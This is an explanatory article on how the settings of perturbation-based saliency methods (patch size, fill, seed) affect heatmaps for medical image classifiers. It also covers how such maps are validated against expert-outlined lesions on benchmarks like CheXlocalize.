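Most clinical studies show one map per scan, made with one patch size, one fill and one random seed, so a reader can't tell whether another reasonable choice would have moved the bright area to the other lung. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) tested this problem on photographs by changing one setting at a time and comparing the new maps with the original.

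They used four classifiers and 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday images. All four classifiers labelled every photograph correctly. Two were ordinary networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The other two had the same designs but were given adversarial training, which teaches a network to ignore tiny pixel changes designed to fool it.

### Comparing two maps

Bansal and colleagues measured similarity in three ways:

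- **Spearman rank correlation** ranks the pixels in each map by importance and compares the rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the maps are unrelated.
- **Structural similarity (SSIM)** compares the average, contrast and pattern of the values in small windows. It is 1 for identical maps.
- **HOG correlation** compares the directions of the edges in the two maps. (HOG stands for histogram of oriented gradients.)

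HOG correlation is a poor way to compare LIME maps. LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same value, so all LIME maps of an image have edges in much the same places. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found a high HOG correlation even between LIME maps of a trained network and LIME maps of the same network with randomised weights.

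SSIM can make faint maps look more alike than they are, because its formula contains a small constant that prevents division by zero. For example, on a scale from −1 to 1, two unrelated maps with the same average value and a standard deviation of 0.2 have an SSIM of about 0.04. If both maps are 20 times fainter, their SSIM is about 0.95. Bansal and colleagues stretched the LIME maps to the full scale but left the occlusion maps as raw changes in probability, so SSIM may understate how much the faint occlusion maps changed.

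Faintness doesn't affect rank correlation, but rank correlation gives every part of the map equal weight. If the most important and tenth most important cells on an 8 by 8 grid swap places, the map's highest point may move to the other lung, but the correlation is still 0.996. If instead the top four cells stay the same and the other 60, all background, change order at random, the correlation averages only 0.18, although both maps mark the same lesion. It therefore also helps to measure how far the peak moves.

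### Patch size and LIME's seed

The table shows the average SSIM between a reference map and maps made by changing one setting. Meaningful Perturbation is Fong and Vedaldi's method of searching for an optimised mask.

| Setting changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | GoogLeNet, adversarially trained | ResNet-50, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion patch, 53 pixels against 52 and 54 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
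| Occlusion patch, 29 pixels against 5, 17, 41 and 53 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| LIME, random seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

For three of the four classifiers, changing only the seed altered the LIME map more, by this measure, than these large changes in patch size altered the occlusion map. Bansal and colleagues also found that LIME maps changed when they raised the number of altered images from 500 to 1,000.

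LIME's most important regions may be more stable than the whole map. *Inpainting Insights* ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images, with the same superpixels each time. It then measured how closely the runs agreed on the ranking of the ten superpixels with the largest average weights, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Ordinary LIME scored 0.889. Two versions that fill the hidden areas with generated content scored 0.852 and 0.723, so a more realistic fill did not make the ranking more stable.

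To see how patch size interacts with object size, Bansal and colleagues put a tennis ball on a black background. Patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps when the ball was 84 pixels wide. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the marked area grew with the patch and became larger than the ball, as expected from the geometry of overlapping squares.

They saw a more extreme case in a photo of a white fence that filled much of the picture. Even a patch of 53 by 53 pixels, which covers 5.6% of a 224 by 224 image, produced almost no response. Pneumonia spread across both lungs could give a similarly blank map.

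### Optimised masks are sensitive too

An optimised mask has no fixed patch size, but the search has settings of its own. Bansal and colleagues tested three of them.

The first setting was the random seed. Fong and Vedaldi start their search from a circle in the centre of the image, which Bansal and colleagues argue suits ImageNet because the main object is usually in the middle. When Bansal and colleagues started from random masks instead, the finished masks for the ordinary classifiers had an average SSIM of only 0.72 to 0.74. This matters for medical images because a lesion can be anywhere, so there is no particular reason to start from the centre.

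They also compared the standard 300 steps with 10, 150 and 450. For a photo of a couch, ResNet-50's mask looked stable at step 209, noisy at steps 289, 309 and 319, stable again at 379 and noisy at 449. The standard stopping point falls in a noisy stretch, and stopping later wouldn't necessarily have helped. With the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the mask settled in about ten steps.

Finally, they changed the blur radius from 10 to 5 and then to 30. More blur made the masks more scattered for the ordinary ResNet-50, but smoother and more compact for the adversarially trained version. A user who increases the blur to hide a large mass may therefore get a noisier map.

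Adversarial training is a limited remedy for this sensitivity to settings. It lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.6% to 56.3%, and it didn't consistently stabilize LIME maps or occlusion maps made with very different patch sizes. Maps from the retrained model would also explain a different classifier from the one in use.

### Why an average can hide the problem

Two seeds can give the same hit rate but different results for every patient. In a set of 100 patients, for example, maps from one seed might hit the lesion only in patients 1 to 50 and maps from the other only in patients 51 to 100, so each seed has a hit rate of 50%.

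The photographs showed a similar but less extreme effect. Changing the patch by one pixel barely altered the occlusion maps, but for ResNet-50 the localisation error of each photograph had a standard deviation of 0.12 on average. If each photograph counts as either a success or a failure, as is usual for this measure, about a fifth to a quarter of them must have switched between the two.

Averaging over many photographs removes most of the variation between seeds. For LIME on ResNet-50, the insertion score of a single photograph had a standard deviation of about 0.042 between seeds. If these differences are independent between photographs, averaging over 1,735 photographs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.001. Researchers who report only the average would then conclude that the seed hardly matters, but a doctor looks at one patient's map, where the variation isn't averaged out.

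Other settings shift the scores of many photographs in the same direction, so they change the average. For LIME, the average insertion score varied 130 times as much with the number of superpixels as with the seed. For Meaningful Perturbation, it varied 74 times as much with the number of steps as with the seed, and 17 times as much with the blur radius as with the seed.

### What photographs can't show about scans

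These figures may not hold for medical images. ImageNet photographs usually show one large object near the centre, while a scan may contain several small lesions or one with no clear edge. Bansal and colleagues also used only photographs that all four classifiers labelled correctly, but doctors may most want a map when the classifier could be wrong.

No medical study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the whole experiment, but a few papers report the same problem. *Vision Foundation Models for Computed Tomography* (2025) describes maps from RELAX, a random-mask method, as "quite biased to selected hyperparameters". The researchers switched to occlusion with a block of 8 by 8 by 8 voxels, but the block size is also a setting that could change the map. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) reports running LIME 20 times for each example because its explanations were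 unstable. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, which uses images of grain, shows two LIME maps that differ for the same grain and classifier because they were made with different superpixels.

The problem can also affect studies that use an occlusion map as a standard for judging other heatmaps. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) does this with a 16 by 16 grid, filling each cell with the image's average value. The researchers repeated the comparison with three seeds and three types of classifier, but a different grid or fill might still change which heatmap looks most faithful.

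Large comparisons of methods don't always vary the seed either. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods, including occlusion, RISE and LIME, on 1,000 photographs and eight classifiers, but used a single seed to keep the computing time manageable.

### Choosing settings with an insertion test

A user could try many combinations of settings and keep the one with the best faithfulness score, instead of choosing by eye. Huber and colleagues did this for networks that play Atari video games. They tried 4,918 combinations across five perturbation methods and scored the maps with an insertion test.

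The occlusion tests used patches from 1 to 10 pixels wide on an 84-pixel image, in black and in grey, with and without a softmax. The table shows the results for black patches without a softmax, which did best. The score combines several standardised results, and higher is better.

| Patch width | Insertion score | Time per map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 6.76 | 10.9 seconds |
| 2 pixels | 2.33 | 2.8 seconds |
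| 3 pixels | 0.32 | 1.3 seconds |
| 4 pixels | −0.06 | 0.7 seconds |

A single black pixel scored highest by a wide margin, but Huber and colleagues used the 2-pixel patch in their main experiments because they had set a limit of three seconds per map.

A one-pixel patch would be a poor choice for most scans, though it may be reasonable for Atari, where important objects can be only a few pixels wide. One pixel covers only 0.06% of a lesion 40 pixels wide, so the change in score could easily be smaller than an artefact response. Testing every pixel in a 224 × 224 image would also take 50,176 runs.

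The insertion test also favours small patches. It restores about 1% of the pixels at a time, in order of importance, so a map scores higher if it ranks individual pixels precisely. A larger patch gives neighbouring pixels similar values, even when it locates the object correctly. A map with a high score for its fine detail may therefore not have found the whole lesion.

The score also depends heavily on the fill. The table shows how well saliency maps for Pac-Man identified the pixels that affected the network's estimate of how well the game was going.

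| Map | Insertion test starting from black | Insertion test starting from random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each occlusion map did far better than a random map in one version of the test and worse than random in the other. The grey patches may have done well with the noise because it averages out to mid-grey. Huber and colleagues averaged the two versions when choosing their settings, but the average doesn't show which fill a doctor should prefer.

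When Poolpol and colleagues blacked out parts of the scan in their breast MRI deletion test, all six heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, scored close to random. The scores ranged only from 0.346 to 0.358, so a user who tuned settings with this version of the test would mostly be choosing between settings with nearly equal scores.

Huber and colleagues still recommend a systematic search rather than adjusting the settings by eye. An insertion test with several fills can help rule out patch sizes whose maps score no better than a random map, but the likely range of lesion sizes is a better guide to patch size than the highest insertion score.

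### Making a stability report

A stability report shows how much a map changes when the user makes other reasonable choices. The following procedure works for occlusion and random masks, and with small changes for optimised masks:

1. **Set aside some patients for choosing the settings.** Include small and large lesions and scans from different machines. Fix the main settings and the alternatives before making maps for anyone else.
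2. **Choose realistic alternatives.** Try half and double the main patch width, and two or three fills that have passed the healthy-tissue check. For random masks, use at least five seeds and several mask counts.
3. **Test patch and fill together.** A black fill may be harmless in a small patch but cause a large artefact response in a big one, and changing one setting at a time can miss this.
4. **Calculate the rank correlation between maps.** Average all the maps down to the coarsest grid first, and leave out the area outside the body.
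5. **Measure how far the peak moves.** Give the distance in millimetres, and ignore movements smaller than the stride.
6. **Report the range.** Give the median and the worst result for each setting, and show the two most different maps for several patients. Label the colour bars in the original units, because rank correlation can't distinguish a strong map from a nearly blank one.

Measuring this variation takes a modest amount of compute for occlusion. Scanning a 224-pixel image with every combination of three patch sizes (16, 32 and 64 pixels) and three fills, at strides of half the patch width, takes 2,802 model runs, fewer than a single RISE map with 4,000 masks.

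For several seeds, the user can average the rank correlation over every pair of maps. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) defines LIME's consistency this way:

consistency = (2/(*R*(*R* − 1))) Σ *ρ*(*a*, *b*),

where *R* is the number of runs, *ρ*(*a*, *b*) is the rank correlation between maps *a* and *b*, and the sum covers each pair once. Five seeds give ten pairs. If the maps disagree, the usual remedy is to draw more masks. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), maps made with different seeds became more alike as the number of masks increased, in line with the formula for sampling noise.

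Differences between maps made with different seeds are always errors, because the user is asking the same question each time. Differences caused by the fill may not be errors, and Sarpong and Commey count them as a fault only when researchers leave the fill unstated or present their map as the only correct one. If a bright area appears with a black fill but disappears with synthetic healthy tissue, the report should show both maps.

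A stable map can still be wrong. For example, a method that marked the centre of every image would pass all these comparisons. Huber and colleagues found a less obvious case in Noise Sensitivity, which blurs small circles of the image. Its maps changed little when they randomised the network's output layer, which has the most direct effect on the decision. This test is worth repeating on a few scans for the report, because a map that barely changes when the output layer is randomised can't faithfully explain the trained classifier.

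#### Why the settings need separate images

Testing many settings and reporting the best result on the same scans exaggerates how well the method works. Huber and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for occlusion alone. If all 40 had a true hit rate of 50%, and their results on 50 scans were independent, the best would score about 65% by chance. Different settings usually give related results on the same scans, so the exaggeration would be smaller, but it could still exceed the difference between two methods.

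The tuning set may not need to be large. Huber and colleagues found that ranking 28 versions of occlusion on ten varied game states gave almost the same order as ranking them on 1,000 states, with rank correlations of about 0.95. They had picked this group of ten as the best of 22 groups, so another group of ten would probably do somewhat worse.

Users should repeat the check when they change the classifier. Nishankar and colleagues ranked heatmap methods by hit rate on each of their eight classifiers, and the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.35. They compared methods, not settings, but a patch size or fill that works for one classifier could easily fail for another.

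### The 2026 reporting recommendations

Two sets of recommendations from 2026 cover parts of this procedure. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* gives advice for each method used on tissue slides. For occlusion, it recommends testing several mask sizes and using plausible fills, such as blur, inpainting or small changes in stain colour. For RISE, it recommends reporting the number, size and stride of the masks. For LIME, it recommends reporting the segmentation and sampling settings, and rank correlations across repeated runs.

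Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for feature attribution in general. The items most relevant to perturbation maps are:

- the classifier and the exact score
- the size of the regions and any smoothing, rescaling or cut-off applied to the map
- the fill and how the masks were drawn
- the number of samples, the seeds and the remaining uncertainty
- a check that the map changes when the network's weights or training labels are randomised
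- at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
- the known weaknesses that apply to the study.

They offer the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Following it would make many published maps much easier to reproduce, but a study could satisfy it without trying a second patch size. Its suggested stability measures mostly test how the map responds to small changes in the image, not to changes in the settings. The list also omits how the researchers chose their settings and whether they used separate images to do so.

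The pathology recommendations also include making at least one gradient-based map and one perturbation map of the same slide and describing where they disagree. Sarpong and Commey caution that before treating a disagreement as meaningful, researchers should check that both methods explain the same score, divide the image into regions of the same size, use comparable fills and have enough samples. For example, a Grad-CAM map of the log-odds and an occlusion map of a saturated probability could differ even if both are correct.

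## Testing a map against lesions marked by experts

A map can stay the same under every reasonable setting and still mark the wrong place. Researchers test for this by comparing maps with regions that experts outlined. Saporta and colleagues built CheXlocalize, a collection of such outlines for chest X-rays, and used it to compare seven heatmap methods, including occlusion.

### The CheXlocalize benchmark

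The test set contains 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on them, such as enlarged hearts, fluid around the lungs and lung lesions. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings independently and marked the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the first two is a benchmark for human performance. It was highest for enlarged hearts, with an average IoU of only 0.72 out of 1.

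For the IoU comparison, Saporta and colleagues counted only X-rays with both an expert outline and a region marked by the map, so a map did not lose points when the classifier missed the finding. Grad-CAM generally did better than the other six methods, and they analysed it in detail. The following results are all for Grad-CAM on one type of network, and none of them describes occlusion:

- Grad-CAM's average IoU was 24.0% lower than the radiologists'.
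- For lung lesions it was 76.2% lower, the largest gap for any finding.
- The average hit rate was 29.4% lower, and 65.9% lower for lung lesions.
- IoU rose with the size of the finding, with a regression coefficient of 0.566.

To calculate the coefficient, the researchers rescaled size so that the smallest example of each finding was 0 and the largest was 1. The fitted IoU is therefore 0.566 higher for the largest examples than for the smallest. The IoU was lower for long, thin shapes (−0.425) and irregular ones (−0.256). Each regression used only one of these features, so some of the effect of shape may be due to size.

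A classifier can also be very accurate while its map localises poorly. For support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, the AUC was 0.969, but Grad-CAM's IoU was 0.163 and its hit rate was 0.355. However, a map can sometimes score higher than the human benchmark. For consolidation, where air spaces in the lung fill with fluid or other material, Grad-CAM's IoU was more than twice the radiologists'.

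### Occlusion at one setting

Saporta and colleagues tested occlusion only with their 40-pixel patch and stride, which made small lesions almost impossible to locate precisely.

A lesion 10 pixels wide measures about 1.25 cm if the X-ray shows 40 cm of the body. Suppose the classifier relies only on this lesion, the lesion lies entirely within one cell of the grid, and the scan always picks the right cell. After enlargement, the map peaks at the centre of the cell. A lesion placed at random within the cell covers that point one time in nine, so the hit rate would be 11%. A cut-off at half the peak would mark about 980 pixels, which limits the IoU to 0.10.

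Saporta and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM did badly partly because its maps had only 14 by 14 values before enlargement. The occlusion maps were even coarser, at 8 by 8. The benchmark is therefore a fair test of occlusion with large patches that don't overlap, but a 20-pixel patch with a 10-pixel stride might have done much better on lung lesions.

### How IoU penalises small lesions

Some of the effect of size comes from the metric. Suppose a map marks a square region of exactly the right size, but *d* pixels to one side of a lesion *L* pixels wide. The IoU is then

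IoU = (*L* − *d*)/(*L* + *d*).

| Lesion width | IoU with a 2-pixel shift | IoU with a 5-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 20 pixels | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 40 pixels | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 80 pixels | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The same 5-pixel error gives an IoU of 0.33 for the smallest lesion and 0.88 for the largest.

Comparing the map with radiologists does not remove this effect. If the radiologists were always 2 pixels off and the map always 5, the map's IoU would be 50% lower than theirs for a 10-pixel lesion but only 7% lower for an 80-pixel one. Grad-CAM's large shortfall on lung lesions could therefore arise even if its error in pixels were the same for every finding. Saporta and colleagues' results don't show whether that error was in fact larger for lung lesions.

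Hit rate has a similar problem, since a peak 10 pixels from the lesion's centre is a hit if the lesion is 80 pixels wide but a miss if it is 10 pixels wide. Distances, like those Major and colleagues measured on mammograms, don't depend on lesion size in this way. A study of small lesions should report the distance in millimetres from the map's peak to the nearest edge of the lesion, alongside IoU and hit rate.

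### The cut-off is another setting

IoU also depends on the cut-off that turns the heatmap into a region. Suppose a round lesion has a radius of 20 pixels, and the map shows a spot centred on it that fades outwards as a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 20 pixels. A cut-off at 61% of the peak gives an IoU of 1.00. A cut-off at 20% marks too large an area and gives 0.31, while one at 80% marks too small an area and gives 0.45.

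Saporta and colleagues chose the cut-off with Otsu's method, which finds the value that best separates bright pixels from dark ones. It needs no expert outlines, but it will mark a region even on a map that contains only artefact responses. They also tried using a separate set of 234 X-rays to choose the cut-off with the best IoU for each finding. This did not significantly change the comparison with radiologists, which is reassuring for Grad-CAM's averages. However, a cut-off that suits large examples of a finding can still fail on small ones.

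### MedicalPatchNet

The newer MedicalPatchNet, from Wienholt and colleagues, avoids covering anything by using a different kind of classifier:

1. Resize the X-ray to 512 by 512 pixels and cut it into 64 squares, each 64 pixels wide.
2. Run the same network on each square separately to get one number per finding.
3. Average the 64 numbers for a finding to get its log-odds, then convert this to a probability.

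The map displays the 64 numbers. The log-odds are their average, so each square's contribution is exact. A square with a value of 6.4, for example, adds 0.1 to the log-odds. An occlusion scan has to estimate this contribution by covering the square, which can cause an artefact response. Wienholt and colleagues can also smooth the map by averaging the results from slightly shifted copies of the image.

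On CheXlocalize, the map had an average hit rate of 0.485, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM on an ordinary network of the same design and 0.814 for radiologists. The two classifiers were almost equally accurate, with average AUCs of 0.907 and 0.908 on the ten findings. The comparison changed both the classifier and the map, so either could explain the higher hit rate. It did not include occlusion.

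The ranking by IoU depends on which X-rays are included. When false alarms and missed findings are included with a score of zero, the better version of the patch map had an average IoU of 0.069, and Grad-CAM had 0.052. Among correct detections only, Grad-CAM had the higher average, 0.227 against 0.168 for the patch map.

The cut-off may explain part of the patch map's low IoU. Wienholt and colleagues tested a raw map and one multiplied by the classifier's probability. For four of the ten findings, the two versions' IoUs on correct detections differed by at most 0.001. This would happen if the chosen cut-off marked almost the whole image, because the IoU would then roughly equal the finding's share of the image.

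#### Results by lesion size

Wienholt and colleagues also split the cases at the median lesion area. The table shows five findings and the plain average of all ten.

| Finding | Hit rate, larger | Hit rate, smaller | IoU, larger | IoU, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.698 | 0.404 | 0.144 | 0.032 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.788 | 0.345 | 0.324 | 0.075 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.475 | 0.308 | 0.143 | 0.003 |
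| Lung lesion | 1.000 | 0.231 | 0.206 | 0.005 |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| Average of all ten | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The maps scored worse on smaller examples of every finding except pneumothorax, where size made almost no difference. Part of the gap is due to the metrics, as the shift example shows, and a large region is also easier to hit by chance.

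The split does not isolate very small lesions. The median area across all findings was 9.92% of the image, equal to a square 12.6 cm on each side on an X-ray 40 cm wide, and most nodules are far smaller. The results suggest that the researchers used this median as the cutoff for every finding. If so, the perfect hit rate for larger lung lesions probably comes from a single X-ray, and the 0.231 for smaller ones from 3 hits in 13.

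Smaller squares would give a finer map, but they leave the network with less context. The AUC for pneumonia was 0.815 with squares 64 pixels wide and 0.906 with squares 256 pixels wide. The AUC for most other findings changed much less.

### Is the classifier or the map at fault?

Saporta and colleagues point out three possible explanations for poor localisation. The classifier may rely on the wrong part of the image, and the map shows this correctly. The classifier may rely on the disease, but the map fails to show it. Or both may be wrong. IoU and hit rate can't distinguish these cases, so someone who trusts them could reject a good classifier because of a bad map.

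The expert's outline may also be a poor standard for the evidence a classifier needs. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of an enlarged heart, where a radiologist outlines the whole heart but a classifier may need only its edges to estimate the width. A faithful map of that classifier would have a low IoU even though the edges are sensible evidence.

A high score can also be misleading. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a classifier that detects fractures only from the laterality marker. A map that highlighted bones at random would sometimes hit a fracture, so it would outscore a map that correctly highlighted the marker.

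MedicalPatchNet removes some of this uncertainty. Since each square's contribution is exact, a raw map that misses the disease suggests a problem with the classifier, the coarseness of the squares or the outline. In one case, the classifiers wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), and MedicalPatchNet's map and three heatmaps of the ordinary network all highlighted a chest tube. Doctors use these tubes to treat the condition, so the classifiers had probably learned to associate the treatment with the disease. Because four methods on two classifiers agreed, a fault in the maps is an unlikely explanation.

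#### Randomising the network

In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) randomised the weights of a pneumonia classifier that had an AUC of 0.98. As they randomised more of the network, Grad-CAM's overlap with the experts' boxes fell sharply, but the overlap for plain gradient maps and two other methods fell little. The localisation scores of those three methods are therefore weak evidence about the trained classifier.

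They also trained the same type of network twice, and the two sets of maps differed considerably. This result is harder to interpret because two networks can reach similar accuracy using different evidence, so both sets of maps could be faithful.

A fuller study by the same group, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), tested eight methods. Five failed the randomisation test on one dataset and two failed on another. Most were also less repeatable than networks trained to locate disease. The researchers recommend using a detection or segmentation network for localisation. This is sensible for anyone with enough expert outlines to train one, but people often use saliency maps because they lack those outlines.

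#### Covering the expert's region

A more direct test needs only a small number of outlines. The user covers the outlined lesion, records the fall in the score, and compares it with the fall from covering an equal area where the map is brightest. If covering the lesion lowers the score more, the map has missed evidence that the classifier uses. If covering the bright area lowers it more, the classifier may be relying on something outside the lesion. Both measurements need a fill that has passed the healthy-tissue check. A second lesion elsewhere in the scan could hide the effect of covering the first.

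In *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology*, Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021) used a related approach on retinal images, treating the experts' outlines as saliency maps. They altered image regions in the order the outlines ranked them and compared the results with those for real maps. This shows how strongly the classifier depends on the regions a clinician would point to. Across all their tests, map quality depended significantly on both the heatmap method and the network design. They tested only methods that use the network's gradients or internal relevance scores, so the results don't cover occlusion.

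### Inserting lesions of known size

Artificial lesions allow a cleaner test because the researcher controls their size and position. If the researcher inserts a lesion into a healthy scan, the difference between the classifier's scores with and without it is the lesion's true effect. The original pixels are also a perfect fill for the area the lesion covers.

Suppose that inserting a 10-pixel nodule raises the log-odds by 3. If the brightest part of an occlusion map over the nodule shows a drop of only 0.2, the map has lost most of the effect. If inserting the nodule raises the log-odds by only 0.1, the classifier barely responds to it, and a faithful map should be nearly dark there. To measure the effect of size, the researcher could:

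1. Choose healthy scans and several positions in each.
2. Insert lesions 10, 20, 40 and 80 pixels wide at each position, with the same contrast and texture.
3. Record how much each lesion raises the score.
4. Make maps with several patch sizes and fills.
5. For each lesion size, report the share of the true effect that appears on the map and the distance from the map's peak to the lesion.

Inserted lesions must look realistic, because the classifier may respond to a visible seam around a lesion instead of the lesion itself. Inserting several lesions at once would also test how redundancy affects the map.

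Existing benchmarks use parts of this design. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes one by Oliveira and colleagues that uses brain MRI scans from 1,007 healthy adults. Each image contains three to five non-overlapping artificial lesions. The classifier labels their shape as compact or irregular, and all lesion pixels count as the correct answer for the map.

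This standard marks exactly where the lesions are, but it is a less exact guide to what the classifier needs. All the lesions in an image have the same type of shape, so the classifier may need to recognise only one. Covering a single lesion might then barely change the score, and an occlusion map could look blank even though the classifier relies entirely on the lesions. A classifier that judges shape may also need only the lesions' edges.

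*Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2024) used synthetic lesions in ten patients to examine a network that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions. The researchers' maps used gradients. For one analysis, they selected 178 lesions of 90 to 120 mm³, about 6 mm across if spherical. Restricting the size makes other influences easier to study but leaves out the effect of size.

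Outside medicine, *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compared nine methods on generated images of simple shapes, each with a correct heatmap. Shvetsov and colleagues' test on artificial blobs in healthy kidneys is closer to a clinical test of perturbation maps, since it included RISE. But the average IoU doesn't show how well RISE would do on blobs of a particular size.

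### Small lesions in the retina

Retinal photographs are a demanding test because some of the earliest signs of diabetic eye disease are tiny. *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning* (Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues, 2020) used 81 photographs on which specialists had marked four kinds of lesion. Microaneurysms, small bulges in the blood vessels, made up only 1% of the marked pixels, while bleeding made up 47%. A score based on ordinary pixel counting would therefore barely drop if a map missed every microaneurysm.

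To correct for this, the researchers gave each microaneurysm pixel about 47 times the weight of a bleeding pixel. They also divided each photograph into a 10 by 10 grid and measured what share of the experts' 15 most important cells were also in the map's top 15. Choosing cells at random would give about 0.15. Ten heatmap methods on three networks scored between 0.21 and 0.51, and Grad-CAM on one of the networks scored highest.

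The best score for microaneurysms alone was 0.42, while the best for soft exudates, pale patches caused by damaged nerve fibres, was only 0.29. The smallest lesions were therefore not the hardest to locate in this test. A likely reason is that a map gets full credit for identifying the right cell, even though the cell is about 45 pixels wide, much larger than a microaneurysm. This scoring suits a map meant to direct a doctor's attention to an area, but it can't show whether the map locates the lesion itself.

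The ten methods did not include occlusion. Van Craenendonck and colleagues mention that Lam and colleagues had used it for diabetic eye disease, but note that researchers usually present heatmaps for only a few images and judge them by eye. A test of occlusion on microaneurysms would need to report the patch size, because a patch that hides a microaneurysm may also hide nearby vessels.

An often-cited result for occlusion on retinal scans is much more favourable. Gandomkar and colleagues describe a study by Kermany and colleagues in which experts confirmed that occlusion had found the most clinically significant area in nearly 95% of OCT images. This test differs from comparing a map with an outline, because an expert who sees the map first may accept a broad bright area around the disease that would have a low IoU.

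### What clinicians make of the maps

Even when a map marks the right place, a doctor still has to work out what it shows. Thirty-six radiologists wrote 1,009 descriptions of 41 areas in Gandomkar and colleagues' lung CT maps. They agreed on the main label, such as "vessel" or "nodule", for only 5 of the 41.

This may not be as bad as it sounds, because the researchers required agreement among everyone who described an area. On average, about 25 radiologists described each area. If each independently had a 95% chance of giving the usual label, all 25 would agree only 28% of the time. Average agreement was much higher, at 72% for correctly classified benign cases and 70% for correctly classified malignant ones. Agreement was strongest on normal structures such as blood vessels, so this agreement doesn't show that the map was useful for finding cancer.

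The radiologists saw only one slice of each scan, which can make a vessel in cross-section hard to tell from a nodule. They also knew the classifier's prediction. In the three benign cases misclassified as malignant, most of the radiologists described the highlighted area as a nodule, and they used several terms associated with cancer more often than in the other benign cases. The map may have encouraged them to agree with the mistake, or these nodules may simply have looked more suspicious. Asking them to describe the same scans first without the map would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

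Some evidence suggests that heatmaps can change diagnoses. Van Craenendonck and colleagues describe a study by Sayres and colleagues in which people graded retinal photographs with help from a classifier. Seeing the classifier's predicted grade and a gradient-based heatmap improved their accuracy for moderate or worse disease. The heatmaps also led some graders to report disease in healthy eyes, though this became less common with practice.

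Ratings by specialists are a weaker form of evidence. Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, asked 21 specialists to rate how well three kinds of heatmap matched the classifier's diagnosis. The specialists rated TRAST highest. This method highlights parts of the image whose internal features differ from the image's average. It does not use the score for any disease, so it would produce the same map whichever diagnosis the user wanted to explain. The researchers say that the ratings measure clinical plausibility, not how the model works.

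Faithfulness scores can't replace clinical judgement either. In *Applicability study of AI attribution methods for ophthalmic image classification*, Yavari, Schmoll and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on retinal images and found that maps with good insertion or deletion scores did not necessarily highlight clinically meaningful structures. The images had no expert outlines of individual lesions, so the researchers judged the maps by eye. They also found the scores less informative for healthy eyes, where the classifier has to rule out disease across the whole image and there is no lesion to highlight.
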